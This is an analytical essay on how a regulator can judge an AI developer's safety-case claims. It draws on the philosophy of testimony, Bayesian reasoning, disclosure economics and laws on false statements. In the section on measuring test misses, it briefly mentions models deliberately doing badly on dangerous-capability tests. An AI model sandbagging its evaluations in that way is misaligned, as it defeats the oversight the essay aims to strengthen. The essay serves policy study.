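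A false report need not be a lie. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) discusses Lackey's later account, on which a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive. Roughly, a group believes something if a significant share of the members who matter believe it and their reasons fit together. In a slightly fictionalised case on Oxford University Press's blog, which fits this account well, every director of the tobacco company Philip Morris accepts the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer, but for financial reasons they agree on the opposite as the company's official position.

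Hyska's own example is harder. A journalist asks a drug company's spokesperson whether an opioid pill is safe if someone crushes it. The spokesperson doesn't know and has no time to ask, so she says it is, guessing that the company believes this. Most of the board know from confidential tests that crushing the pill makes it dangerous. The company has asserted something it believes to be false, but on many accounts of group intention, it did not intend to deceive and so did not lie. Hyska then supposes that a scheming executive kept the spokesperson ignorant so that this would happen. To call that a lie, Lackey would have to allow that a group can intend something that hardly any of its members have in mind, and Hyska argues that this conflicts with a principle on which the rest of Lackey's account depends.

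A safety case can contain a false statement even when no one intends to deceive. Suppose an engineer runs the virology test six times, and the fourth run scores above the danger threshold. She suspects a formatting fault and says so in her notes. The head of testing writes that he excluded one "anomalous" run. The safety lead shortens this to "scores were consistently below the threshold", and an executive who has never heard of the fourth run signs C4. The statement is false, but the executive believes it, and the other three had come to think of the fourth run as a fault rather than a result. All four might qualify for the exception in California's law for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

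The same problem makes C5 hard to apply. If two engineers out of several hundred staff know about a serious incident, it is far from clear that the developer knows about it, and on Lackey's account of group belief, the developer probably doesn't even believe it happened. Hyska adds that a group can be wrong about its own beliefs, because most members may believe something while each thinks the others don't.

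Companies can also choose afterwards whether to blame individual employees or the company as a whole. Hyska recounts two of Lackey's examples. Volkswagen attributed its cheating on emissions tests to "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, accepted complete responsibility as a company and denied that any employee deserved blame.

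A law could instead require a named signatory to make inquiries before she signs. She would have to ask each team whether any run had scored above the threshold, including runs the team had discarded. The engineer would then have to mention the fourth run or knowingly hide it. Ignorance would no longer excuse a signatory who hadn't asked, so a schemer would gain less by keeping information from her. For C5, the regulator could find out whom the signatory asked and what they answered, instead of trying to work out what a company knows. But the signatory would still work for the developer and share its interest in the release, and she could learn only what her colleagues had recorded or were willing to tell her.

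### Whether a financial interest is enough for doubt

A developer's financial interest is at most a reason to think the developer is unreliable, which is a different kind of defeater from evidence that its statement is false. Hardwig's exception for interested experts is based on this doubt about reliability.

If a financial interest were always a defeater, an official could not accept by default anything a developer says about its own product, even the number of questions in a test. That seems too strict, because a developer rarely gains anything by lying about such details. Burge's wording suggests a more lenient rule, under which the official accepts the report unless she has reason to suspect that the interest is influencing what the developer says. For example, she might notice that the numbering of the test runs skips from 14 to 16, or that the developer raised the danger threshold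 after seeing the results.

The lenient rule works only where distortion would leave signs she could see. Suppose she gives C1 and C4 each a 20% chance of being false. A false C1 would produce a visible oddity 60% of the time, because other people will use the model, while a false C4 would do so only 5% of the time. True claims never produce one. If she sees nothing odd, the chance that C1 is false falls to about 9%. The chance that C4 is false falls only to about 19%, so finding no reason to doubt C4 is almost no evidence that it is true.

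Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, considers an extreme version of this problem. A man called Ted believes whatever his online sources tell him and would never notice a reason to doubt them. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that Ted can avoid false beliefs if he learns to screen out false statements or if somebody makes his sources reliable. Making the sources reliable may well be easier, because experiments have found that people detect deception only slightly more often than chance. For the same reason, an official who judges an engineer's honesty by talking to him may well be wrong. Schools make sources reliable when they choose qualified teachers and accurate textbooks so that students can believe what they are taught.

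This is a good answer for students, because somebody else has checked their textbooks. But the regulator is the one who is supposed to check AI developers' reports, so Ahlstrom-Vij's argument is a reason to make those reports more reliable but doesn't entitle the regulator to assume they already are.

A better rule lies between the strict one and the lenient one. A developer's financial interest is a reason to doubt a statement if the developer gains when others believe it and the regulator would probably find no evidence if it were false.

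### A weak default and the five claims

Someone who favours default acceptance can agree with all of this. The default can be weak, so that a modest reason for doubt overturns it. It can also cover only routine facts, and lapse when the stakes rise or something looks wrong. This is the most plausible version of the position, and probably close to what a careful official already does. But the invented safety case is about a biological weapon, so the stakes are high from the start, and the default lapses for the claims the official most needs to settle. For those, she needs a positive reason to believe the developer, or evidence of her own.

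For C1, the official can accept the reported date and design of the test and then judge whether the design was good. The score matters too much to accept by default, but she can use it as a starting point, since others may later test the model and contradict it.

C2 looks routine and is usually true. But a developer can ship the wrong version by accident, and the whole case depends on the right one having been shipped. Accepting C2 by default is therefore good enough for planning the review but not for approving the release.

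The default gives the official very little support for accepting C3, because a false statement about past training may never be discovered, and the person who signs it may be repeating what several teams said about different stages. C4 has much the same problem, except that a gap in the numbering of the runs might reveal a false statement. If the official finds a gap, she should stop accepting the developer's other statements about its tests until somebody explains the gap.

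With C5, the official can usually believe an admission, since it goes against the developer's interest. If the developer says it knows of no serious incident, the official learns at most that nobody told the signatory about one, and the signatory may not have asked.

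## Accepting a report only on evidence of the developer's reliability

An official who cannot accept a safety case by default needs a positive reason to think that the developer found out the truth and reported it. In *Of Miracles*, Hume argues that belief in testimony always needs such a reason, and that it has to come from experience. He thinks we should believe each kind of report only as firmly as its record deserves. If a hundred cases point one way and fifty the other, the outcome is doubtful, while a hundred to one justifies a good deal of confidence. He also thinks we should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, hesitate or insist too strongly, or "have an interest in what they affirm". Two of these reasons for suspicion apply to almost any safety case, because the developer is usually the only witness and wants to release the product.

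Hume thought that the content of a report matters as well as its source. The more unusual the alleged fact, the less a witness's testimony supports it. When somebody tells him that a dead man came back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that this happened or that the speaker is lying or mistaken. An official who reads that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon can likewise ask whether this is more probable than the developer lying or being mistaken. A model without this ability would not be extraordinary, so ordinary evidence of the developer's reliability might be enough. But if most models of similar size and training turned out to have the ability, a report that this one lacks it would need much stronger support.

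### Sincerity and competence

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends a version of Hume's view against Coady's objection that nobody has done enough checking to support it. She agrees that nobody can show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on some testimony, but denies that a hearer needs to. The hearer needs grounds for believing a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion, and can draw on everything she already knows, including what other people have taught her. An official may therefore use a virology textbook to judge a developer's test, but may not use the developer's own word as evidence that the developer is reliable, because that would be circular.

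For Fricker, a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if he is sincere and competent on the point. He is sincere if he believes what he asserts, and competent if the statement would be true were he to assert it sincerely. A test team that believes in a badly designed test is sincere but not competent. If a team runs an excellent test and leaves out the worst result, it may lack only sincerity.

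Fricker requires the hearer to stay alert throughout for signs of untrustworthiness, though she doesn't ask for the vetting a security service would do. The hearer may assume that the speaker is sincere unless she notices signs of duplicity. She may assume competence only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On anything else, she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. When a great deal depends on a statement, she should also be slower to accept it without checking the speaker's credentials.

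This requirement is much the same as a weak default for the date of a test, but it is stricter for C1. Even if the official has looked for problems and found none, she is not entitled to assume that the developer can tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon. She needs to know something about how good the developer's testers are.

Fricker's treatment of sincerity is less convincing. She thinks insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner because few people are expert liars. The deception experiments that Ahlstrom-Vij cites count against this, and a written report has no tone of voice to judge.

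A regulator also has reason to ask for evidence of sincerity in particular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Faulkner's argument that a hearer wants the truth, while a speaker wants to be believed and would do best if the hearer trusted him and left him free to tell the truth or not. Mona Simion replies that a speaker who wants to be believed may also want to tell the truth for reasons of his own. A developer often does, since its own engineers need to know what the model can do. But the two wishes conflict when a true answer would prevent a release, and that is when the regulator most needs to know whether C4 is true.

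A developer might feel insulted if an official asks for proof of its honesty. Sandy Goldberg, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, thinks that hearers owe speakers a proper assessment of their authority, but not belief. A regulator that assesses every developer in the same way gives each one what Goldberg thinks it is owed.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Unlike the layperson, a regulator may have experts on its staff, and it usually has only the developer to listen to, because nobody else has seen the evidence.

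A safety case already gives the regulator the developer's arguments. Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from a debate even if she cannot judge the technical premises. If one expert can answer every objection and his opponent can answer none, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show good coaching. This method needs an opponent, so a regulator might have one of its own specialists argue that the model is dangerous and see how the developer's engineers respond. The exercise could show that the developer had poor grounds for inferring from a low score that the model is harmless. It would do little to establish C3 or C4, because the engineers could answer every objection well and still be wrong about what happened in training.

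Agreement from other experts is hard to get before a release, when few outsiders can use the model. After the release, academics and rival companies can run their own tests, which bear mainly on C1. Goldman adds that another expert's agreement counts as further evidence only if it is at least partly independent of the first expert's view.

Appraisals are easier to find. An official can look up the testers' qualifications, ask other specialists about them, and read published grades of developers' safety frameworks, such as those by Stelling and colleagues. But Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement. The body that awards it vouches that the holder has mastered methods the body believes in, and those methods may be poor. He mentions Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, which found that credentials were plentiful but the expertise behind them was seriously in doubt.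 Testing AI models for dangerous abilities is a young field, so a tester's credentials may show only that she has learned the field's current methods.

A developer has an interest in releasing its model, and it is hard to know how much to discount its report for that. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs and that the nonprofit-sponsored reports were always right. Then 38 drugs in every 100 deserved an unfavourable conclusion, and at most 5 of them got one in the company-sponsored reports. Those reports cleared at least 33 of the 38, or 87%, so a favourable report would be at most 1.15 times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one, and almost worthless as evidence that the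 drug was good.

That is a worst case. Companies may sponsor research mostly on their more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap without any bias. The study also compared conclusions, which are more open to interpretation than test scores. Still, it suggests that a financial interest can greatly affect published findings, and Goldman notes that this can happen without anybody lying. He worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because outsiders have more trouble detecting them. If researchers habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding, they will also appraise one another's work too generously.

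### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence about an expert's reliability. A layperson cannot judge most technical claims when an expert makes them, but she can judge some of them later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

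Some of a developer's claims will become checkable in this way. If a developer reports that a model lacks an ability and users find the ability a month after release, the official learns something about the developer's tests. But C3 and C4 may never become checkable, so a developer could build an excellent record on the claims outsiders can check without anyone learning anything about the rest.

A good record can also be easy to earn. If 80% of models are harmless, a developer that calls every model harmless will be right 80% of the time. Goldman points out that an expert is unlikely to guess correctly when a question has many possible answers. A regulator could therefore ask for numerical predictions before the results are known, such as the new model's score on a test that the regulator's staff will run, or how many ways around its safeguards users will find in the first three months.

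Even a hard-earned record may mislead if the developer's incentives change. Fricker thinks a hearer should try to explain why a speaker is making a statement, not just extrapolate from his past accuracy. Her example is Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food from the farmer on the morning he comes to kill it. She remarks that the chicken would have been less surprised if it had considered why he was feeding it. A developer may have reported honestly on ten models that passed easily, but the official hasn't seen how it reports on one that fails a month before launch.

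### How much a clean report should change an official's mind

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to say how much a report should change someone's confidence in a claim. The amount depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers in the following example are invented.

An official is 80% confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability before she reads the safety case. If the model lacks the ability, the developer has a 95% chance of sending a clean report and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the model has the ability, the chance of a clean report is still 30%. Weak tests that miss the ability, including tests on which the model deliberately does badly, account for 20 of those percentage points. The other 10 come from selection or concealment, when the tests reveal the ability but the result never reaches the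 regulator.

Among 1,000 such models, 800 are harmless, and 760 of these get clean reports. The other 200 are dangerous, and 60 of them get clean reports too. So 760 of the 820 clean reports concern harmless models, and the official's confidence should rise to about 93%:

P(harmless | clean report) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 0.93

The likelihood ratio for a clean report is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If the developer sent clean reports 95% of the time regardless of what it found, the ratio would be 1, and the official should remain 80% confident that the model is harmless, however good the report looked. A bad report has more effect than a clean one because it is 14 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one (0.70/0.05). It would leave her 78% confident that the model is dangerous.

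Better tests and greater candour would both make a clean report more reliable, but the effect of each depends on the other. The tests in the example reveal the ability in 160 of the 200 dangerous models, and the developer leaves out 20 of those 160 results, or one in eight. Better tests would give the developer more bad results to leave out. In the table, the developer still leaves out one in eight unless the row shows a different rate.

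| Change | Chance of a clean report if the model is dangerous | Confidence after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30% | 92.7% |
| Developer leaves out half as many bad results | 25% | 93.8% |
| Tests miss half as many dangerous models | 21% | 94.7% |
| Both of these | 16% | 96.1% |
| Developer leaves out nothing | 20% | 95.0% |
| Tests miss nothing | 12.5% | 96.8% |

With these numbers, perfect tests would raise the official's confidence more than perfect honesty would, because even an honest developer can report only what its tests reveal. A second clean report from an independent tester would raise that confidence further.

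### When 93% is not enough

Whether 93% is high enough depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that wrongly relying on a clean report is 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing to. If p is the probability that the model is harmless, relying has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p), and refusing has an expected loss of p. Relying is better only if p is greater than 20/21, or about 95.2%.

In the example, the official's confidence of 93% is too low to justify relying on the report, because the expected loss from relying is about 1.46, against 0.93 for refusing. If the developer were perfectly candid, the official's confidence would rise to 95.0%, still slightly below the threshold. To reach the threshold through better tests alone, the developer would have to cut the share of dangerous models that its tests miss from 20% to about 7%.

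An official can refuse to rely on a report for now and ask for another test. If the model proves harmless, the mistake has only caused a few weeks' delay. Because a temporary refusal does less harm if it is wrong, the official should be more confident before relying on the report. If wrongly relying were 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the official would need to be about 99% confident in the report.

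### Who decides which mistake is worse

An official who thinks wrongly relying is only ten times as bad would accept the same report, because her bar would be about 91%. She and her colleagues could still agree on every fact about the model. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, Wilholt traces the term to Carl Hempel. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements about such risks as part of their work, and Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000.

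Wilholt shows that a tester cannot avoid the problem by choosing whichever method is right most often. He imagines giving a rapid HIV test to all 80 million people in Germany, of whom about 40,000 have the virus. The test finds virtually all of them, but it also wrongly flags 239,880 healthy people. A fake test that always comes back negative would be useless, yet it would make only 40,000 mistakes and be right 99.95% of the time, against 99.70% for the real test. Overall accuracy doesn't show the balance between missed cases and false alarms, and somebody has to choose that balance. Wilholt adds a third consideration, which he calls power, meaning how often a method gives any definite result for a given amount of effort. A developer could reduce both kinds of mistake by testing for another year, but it would then have far fewer results.

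In the invented safety case, the developer made this choice when it set the danger threshold in C1. Suppose a lower threshold would cut the share of dangerous models that the tests miss from 20% to 5%, but raise false alarms among harmless models from 5% to 15%. For every 1,000 models, about 26 fewer dangerous ones would get clean reports, and 80 more harmless ones would be flagged as dangerous. A regulator that counts a wrong release as 20 times as bad as a wrong delay should want the lower threshold. The developer might well count it as only twice as bad, and so keep the higher threshold, because it bears the full cost of lost sales while other people bear much of the harm from a dangerous release. It could then truthfully report a score "below the threshold" for a model that the public would want held back.

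Choices about what to test for have the same effect. Wilholt discusses a proposal from a workshop of the German Association for Plant Biotechnology to start every safety experiment on genetically modified plants from a causal hypothesis. This would prevent some false alarms from chance correlations, but it would also make researchers more likely to miss harms nobody had thought of. A virology test has the same weakness if it covers only the routes to a weapon that its designers could imagine.

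Scientific communities deal with this problem partly by convention. If everybody uses the same cut-off for statistical significance, a reader can judge a result without guessing its author's values. A reader who disagrees with the cut-off can still use the result, as long as she knows the convention. A regulator has no such convention to rely on when a developer chooses its own threshold. The regulator could set the threshold itself, or it could ask for the score and the estimated rates of false positives and false negatives, then apply its own threshold.

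### Guessed numbers and short records

An official would have to guess most of the numbers in this calculation. If she starts at 90% confidence instead of 80%, the same clean report raises it to about 97%, and she should rely on the report. If she starts at 70%, it raises her confidence to only 88%. Her starting confidence may also come partly from the developer's earlier reports, in which case she is counting the developer's word twice. Much of what she could learn about the developer's competence, such as how it designs tests and who runs them, also comes from the developer, which is the circularity that Fricker rules out.

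Track records also provide limited evidence of reliability. Wilholt observes that many scientific teams exist only for a single study, so nobody can judge them by their past work. He adds that a group's trustworthiness depends on its organisation as well as its members. A developer lasts longer than a single study, but the team that produced its last safety case may now have a new head or less control over what goes into the report. The team's methods may also fail on the new model even if they worked on weaker ones.

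The official can roughly measure one of the numbers, how often the test misses an ability that a model has. Wilholt mentions a rule in toxicology that animal experiments should include a positive control, a group that shows whether the experiment can detect the kind of effect in question. A regulator could likewise ask to see the virology test run on a model known to have the ability, perhaps one trained for the purpose. If the test often misses the ability there, a low score is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it. To cover sandbagging, the control would have to include models trained to do badly on purpose. There is no comparable way to measure how often a developer leaves out bad results.

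She can use ranges for the other numbers. Suppose she thinks that the tests miss between 15% and 30% of dangerous models, that the developer leaves out between 5% and 15% of its bad results, and that her starting confidence should be between 70% and 90%. After a clean report, her confidence could be anywhere from about 85% to 98%, so she can't decide from these ranges whether to rely on the report.

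She can still use her ranges to decide which problem to work on. If the tests were perfect, at most 15% of dangerous models would get clean reports, because the developer left out their bad results. If the developer were perfectly candid instead, the tests would still miss at least 15% of dangerous models. So fixing the tests would help at least as much as fixing the candour, wherever the true numbers lie within her ranges. But if she thinks the developer might leave out as many as 40% of its bad results, she can no longer tell which matters more, and she should start by asking for a list of every test it ran.

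## Relying on disclosure rules and penalties

A developer that leaves bad results out of its report can also leave them off a list of its tests. The developer's record is too short for a regulator to rule this out, and she has no good way to measure the honesty of its staff. But she may be able to rely on the report without judging the developer's honesty. A customer who knows that the law fines pubs for short measures can rely on the size of her drink without knowing anything about the landlord. On this view, a developer's report is credible if the developer would lose more than it gained by lying or staying silent.

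The theory behind this view comes from economics. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic models of such reports into two groups. In models of "cheap talk", nobody can verify what the speaker says, and lying does him no harm. In models of "verifiable disclosure", he can withhold information but cannot lie. Most safety cases fall between these extremes, and a regulator can use rules and penalties to move them away from cheap talk.

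### What an official can learn from cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an informed speaker and a listener whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the speaker in effect divides the possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in.

Suppose that a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, that every value is equally likely, and that only the developer knows it. The official wants to set the model's freedom equal to its safety, where 0 is a small trial and 1 is an unrestricted release. The developer always wants 0.1 more freedom than that, and each side is less satisfied the further the decision is from what it wants. If the official believed any exact number the developer reported, the developer would add 0.1 to the true one.

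The official can still learn something from a vaguer report. Suppose the developer says "low" if the number is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The official then grants the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. It prefers the result of saying "low" when the number is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

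The cut-off in this example is 0.5 minus twice the gap between what the two sides want. If the gap reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to 0, so the developer says "high" whatever it knows. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) covers the two limiting cases: the speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, and the listener learns nothing if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

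Developers and regulators both want to avoid a catastrophe, so a clean report on C1 is some evidence even without a penalty for false reporting. But a developer determined to release its model whatever the tests showed would send a clean report every time, so the official should ignore its reports.

### Why silence can give a bad result away

The official is much better off if the developer can prove its results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published work in 1981 on what happens when a speaker can withhold the truth but not misstate it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the main result with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 reveal their grades. Anyone who meets a silent student will expect an average of 2.9, so students between 2.9 and 3.8 do better by revealing theirs. The expected average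 of the silent students then falls to 2.45, so those just above 2.45 also have a reason to reveal theirs, and so on. In the end, only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from speaking.

Economists call this unravelling. Wherever the cut-off is, the average of the silent students is below it, so a student just under the cut-off would gain by speaking. A regulator could apply the same logic to a developer without trusting it, just by assuming the worst about any result she didn't see.

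Unravelling requires, among other conditions, that the developer loses nothing by disclosing. Smith also describes models by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) in which disclosure causes the developer a loss, such as that of a commercial secret. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the loss is 0.1 on the same scale, the developer hides every result below 0.2. Disclosing a result of exactly 0.2 leaves it with 0.1, which is also the average of the hidden results.

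Publishing the results of tests for dangerous abilities can be harmful, because a model's answers about virology might help someone make a weapon. According to the text in AGORA, California's law lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A developer should have much less reason to withhold the same answers from a regulator who would see them in private, so the regulator has more reason to be suspicious if it refuses.

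### When the official cannot tell whether there was a test

Unravelling also requires the official to know that a result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Smith sets out a version of this answer that also draws on Jung and Kwon (1988).

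The same model applies to a developer's tests. Suppose a test gives a result from 0, for a very dangerous AI system, to 1, for a very safe one, and every result is equally likely. The probability that the developer has run the test is *r*, and a developer that hasn't run it cannot prove that. The developer wants the official to think as well of the system as possible, so it discloses results above some threshold *T* and hides those below.

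A developer with a result of exactly *T* must gain nothing by either speaking or staying silent. So *T* must equal the result that the official expects when she hears nothing. She hears nothing if the developer did not run the test, which has probability 1 − *r* and leaves her expecting 0.5. She also hears nothing if it ran the test and got a result below *T*, which has probability *rT* and an average result of *T*/2. Weighting each expectation by its probability gives:

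*T* = [(1 − *r*) × 0.5 + *rT* × *T*/2] / [(1 − *r*) + *rT*]

Multiplying out gives *rT*² + 2(1 − *r*)*T* − (1 − *r*) = 0.

If *r* is 0.5, this simplifies to *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, so *T* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If *r* is 0.9, it becomes 9*T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, so *T* is (√10 − 1)/9, or about 0.24. If the official thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, a developer that did run it therefore hides any result in the bottom 41% of the range. At 90%, it hides the bottom 24%, and at 99%, it still hides the bottom 9%. Full unravelling occurs only when the official is certain that the developer ran the test.

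The official's estimates are right on average because she allows for hidden results, but she has to treat every silent developer alike. At *r* = 0.5 she acts as if the result were 0.41, which is far too generous to a model that scored 0.05 and slightly unfair to a developer that never ran the test. About 29% of silent developers are hiding a bad result at *r* = 0.5, compared with 68% at *r* = 0.9. She should therefore be more suspicious of silence from a developer that usually tests, even though such a developer hides a smaller share of its results.

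### Registering tests in advance

An official can remove the uncertainty about any one test by requiring it. C4 is harder because it covers every test, including those that nobody required. A regulator could require developers to register tests in advance. Before each run, the developer would record which model it was testing and how, and afterwards it would add the result or explain why there wasn't one. The official would then know that a result should exist and could assume the worst possible result if none was reported.

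Another model of the same kind supports this. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the threshold for disclosure falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Registration also protects developers that never ran the test, because they no longer look as if they are hiding something.

For the developer that ran a test ten times and reported only the lowest score, the register would show nine runs without results. If the rules required a separate entry for each run, it would also list the fourth run of the virology test, which the head of testing dropped as "anomalous".

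A register can't reveal a test that the developer never entered, so the regulator could make failing to register a test a violation. This would be easier to prove than a misleading report, because a single log file from an unregistered run would be enough and nobody would have to argue about what the summary implied. The rules would still need to define a test, or an engineer who spent an afternoon asking the system hostile questions could break the law without knowing it. With these rules, registration gives the official a much better reason to believe C4 than the developer's signature does.

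### How people interpret silence

Unravelling also fails if the listener isn't suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

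Officials may do better than the participants did, since they are professionals and the experiment was a simple game. But they also get little feedback, because a regulator might see only a few new models from each developer in a year and might never find out what a developer left out of a report. It would be safer for the rules to set out in advance how to treat a missing result, for example by counting it as a failed test. An official under pressure to approve a release then wouldn't have to decide how suspicious to be.

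Companies may be more forthcoming than the theory predicts. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often managers forecast bad news. He suggests that some managers want a reputation for openness and that others fear a lawsuit if they withhold bad news. An AI developer might disclose a bad result for either reason, but a regulator has more control over the second.

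### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a false statement if the gain from the lie is less than the penalty times the probability that the regulator detects the lie, proves the case and collects the money. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion has a 20% chance of having to pay. A $1 million penalty then has an expected cost of $200,000, while a penalty of 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, has an expected cost of $240 million.

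Whether either penalty is large enough depends on how much the developer gains by lying. Suppose a false C4 lets the developer release its model a month earlier and earn an extra $100 million in profit. The $1.2 billion penalty would deter the lie if the chance of detection were above about 8%, but the $1 million penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain.

The chance of detection also differs between claims. In the earlier example, a false C1 was far more likely to leave visible signs than a false C4. If every such sign led to the full penalty, the expected costs would be as follows.

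| Chance of a penalty | Penalty of $1 million | Penalty of $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (a false C1) | $600,000 | $720 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $240 million |
| 5% (a false C4) | $50,000 | $60 million |

So even the larger penalty would not deter a false C4 worth $100 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion. This is a financial version of Hardwig's objection to Blais that cheats are caught too rarely for self-interest to keep people honest. A regulator can make detection more likely, for example by registering tests or protecting employees who report wrongdoing.

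Besides being fined, a developer caught in a serious lie might lose customers, investors and staff, and those losses could be far larger than $1 million. But it suffers them only if someone discovers the lie, so, like fines, they deter a false C4 less than a false C1.

### What the laws punish

California bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers, which have heavier duties under the Act, also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but face no fine under the Act.

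Legislators weakened these provisions before the bill passed. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exception for reasonable, good-faith statements among the amendments, and a California Legislature analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The Act doesn't specify whether a safety case with five false claims counts as one violation or five, but even five maximum penalties, at $1 million each, would total only $5 million.

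New York's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is very similar, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster notes that an amendment reduced these limits from $10 million and $30 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest", which seems accurate for a company with billions in revenue.

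The European Union can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Fines must also be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change them, so the actual fine could be lower than the $1.2 billion maximum in the example.

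Article 101 covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". "Incomplete" is useful for C4 because a developer that discloses nine runs out of ten has given an incomplete answer, even if all nine scores are accurate. But these words appear in the same clause as the duty to answer the Commission's formal requests, so they probably don't apply to everything a developer volunteers. A false statement in a model report might still break another part of the Act. An official who wants C4 to carry this penalty should ask about it in a formal request under Article 91, which requires the Commission to mention the possible fines.

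The California and European laws differ more in their financial penalties than in how they treat fault. Suppose an executive signs C4 without knowing about the fourth run. In California, the good-faith exception applies only if the statement was also reasonable, and a court might decide that it was unreasonable not to ask. In Europe, the Commission would have to find that the company was at least negligent, and it could cite the same failure to ask.

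These laws are too new for anyone to know how often a false report will lead to a penalty, and New York's isn't in force yet. The 20% chance of detection is therefore a guess, and the true figure could be much lower.

### Honest mistakes and tests that nobody runs

A penalty for lying doesn't deter a developer that believes its own false report. In the earlier calculation, even perfect candour left the official slightly short of the confidence she needed, so penalties that ended concealment would not be enough.

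Fines for negligence help a little, since they give the developer a reason to check its work. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would pay the same amount for an accident whether the developer lied or made a mistake, so it would have a reason to look for both. However, insurers price risks partly from past claims, and there are few or none for AI catastrophes. The worst catastrophes might also cost more than an insurer could pay.

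Penalties can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Suppose an optional test costs $1 million to run and has a 20% chance of revealing a problem that would delay the release and cost the developer $100 million. If the developer can safely hide the result, the test costs $1 million, and its engineers might run it out of curiosity. If the developer has to disclose the result, the expected cost rises to $21 million. It may decide not to run the test, and can truthfully report that it knows of no problem.

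Registration doesn't solve this, because a developer can avoid a bad entry in the register by running fewer tests. Regulators would also need to require a minimum set of tests. C5 needs a similar rule that lets a developer claim to know of no serious incident only if it has monitored its staff's use of the model to a set standard.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that systems of accountability can damage the work they are supposed to measure. Officials choose indicators that are easy to measure, and professionals then work towards them. Exam passes, for example, are at best a stand-in for good teaching. She also thought that people who expect their words to become public may write bland, evasive reports. She still wanted accountability, but of a more intelligent kind.

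Both problems could affect AI developers. If approval depends on the score in C1, a developer has a reason to train its model to do well on that particular test. If penalties depend on what its staff knew, the staff have a reason to write less down. A cautious lawyer might advise engineers not to keep notes like the ones on the fourth run, and the regulator would lose some of its best evidence.

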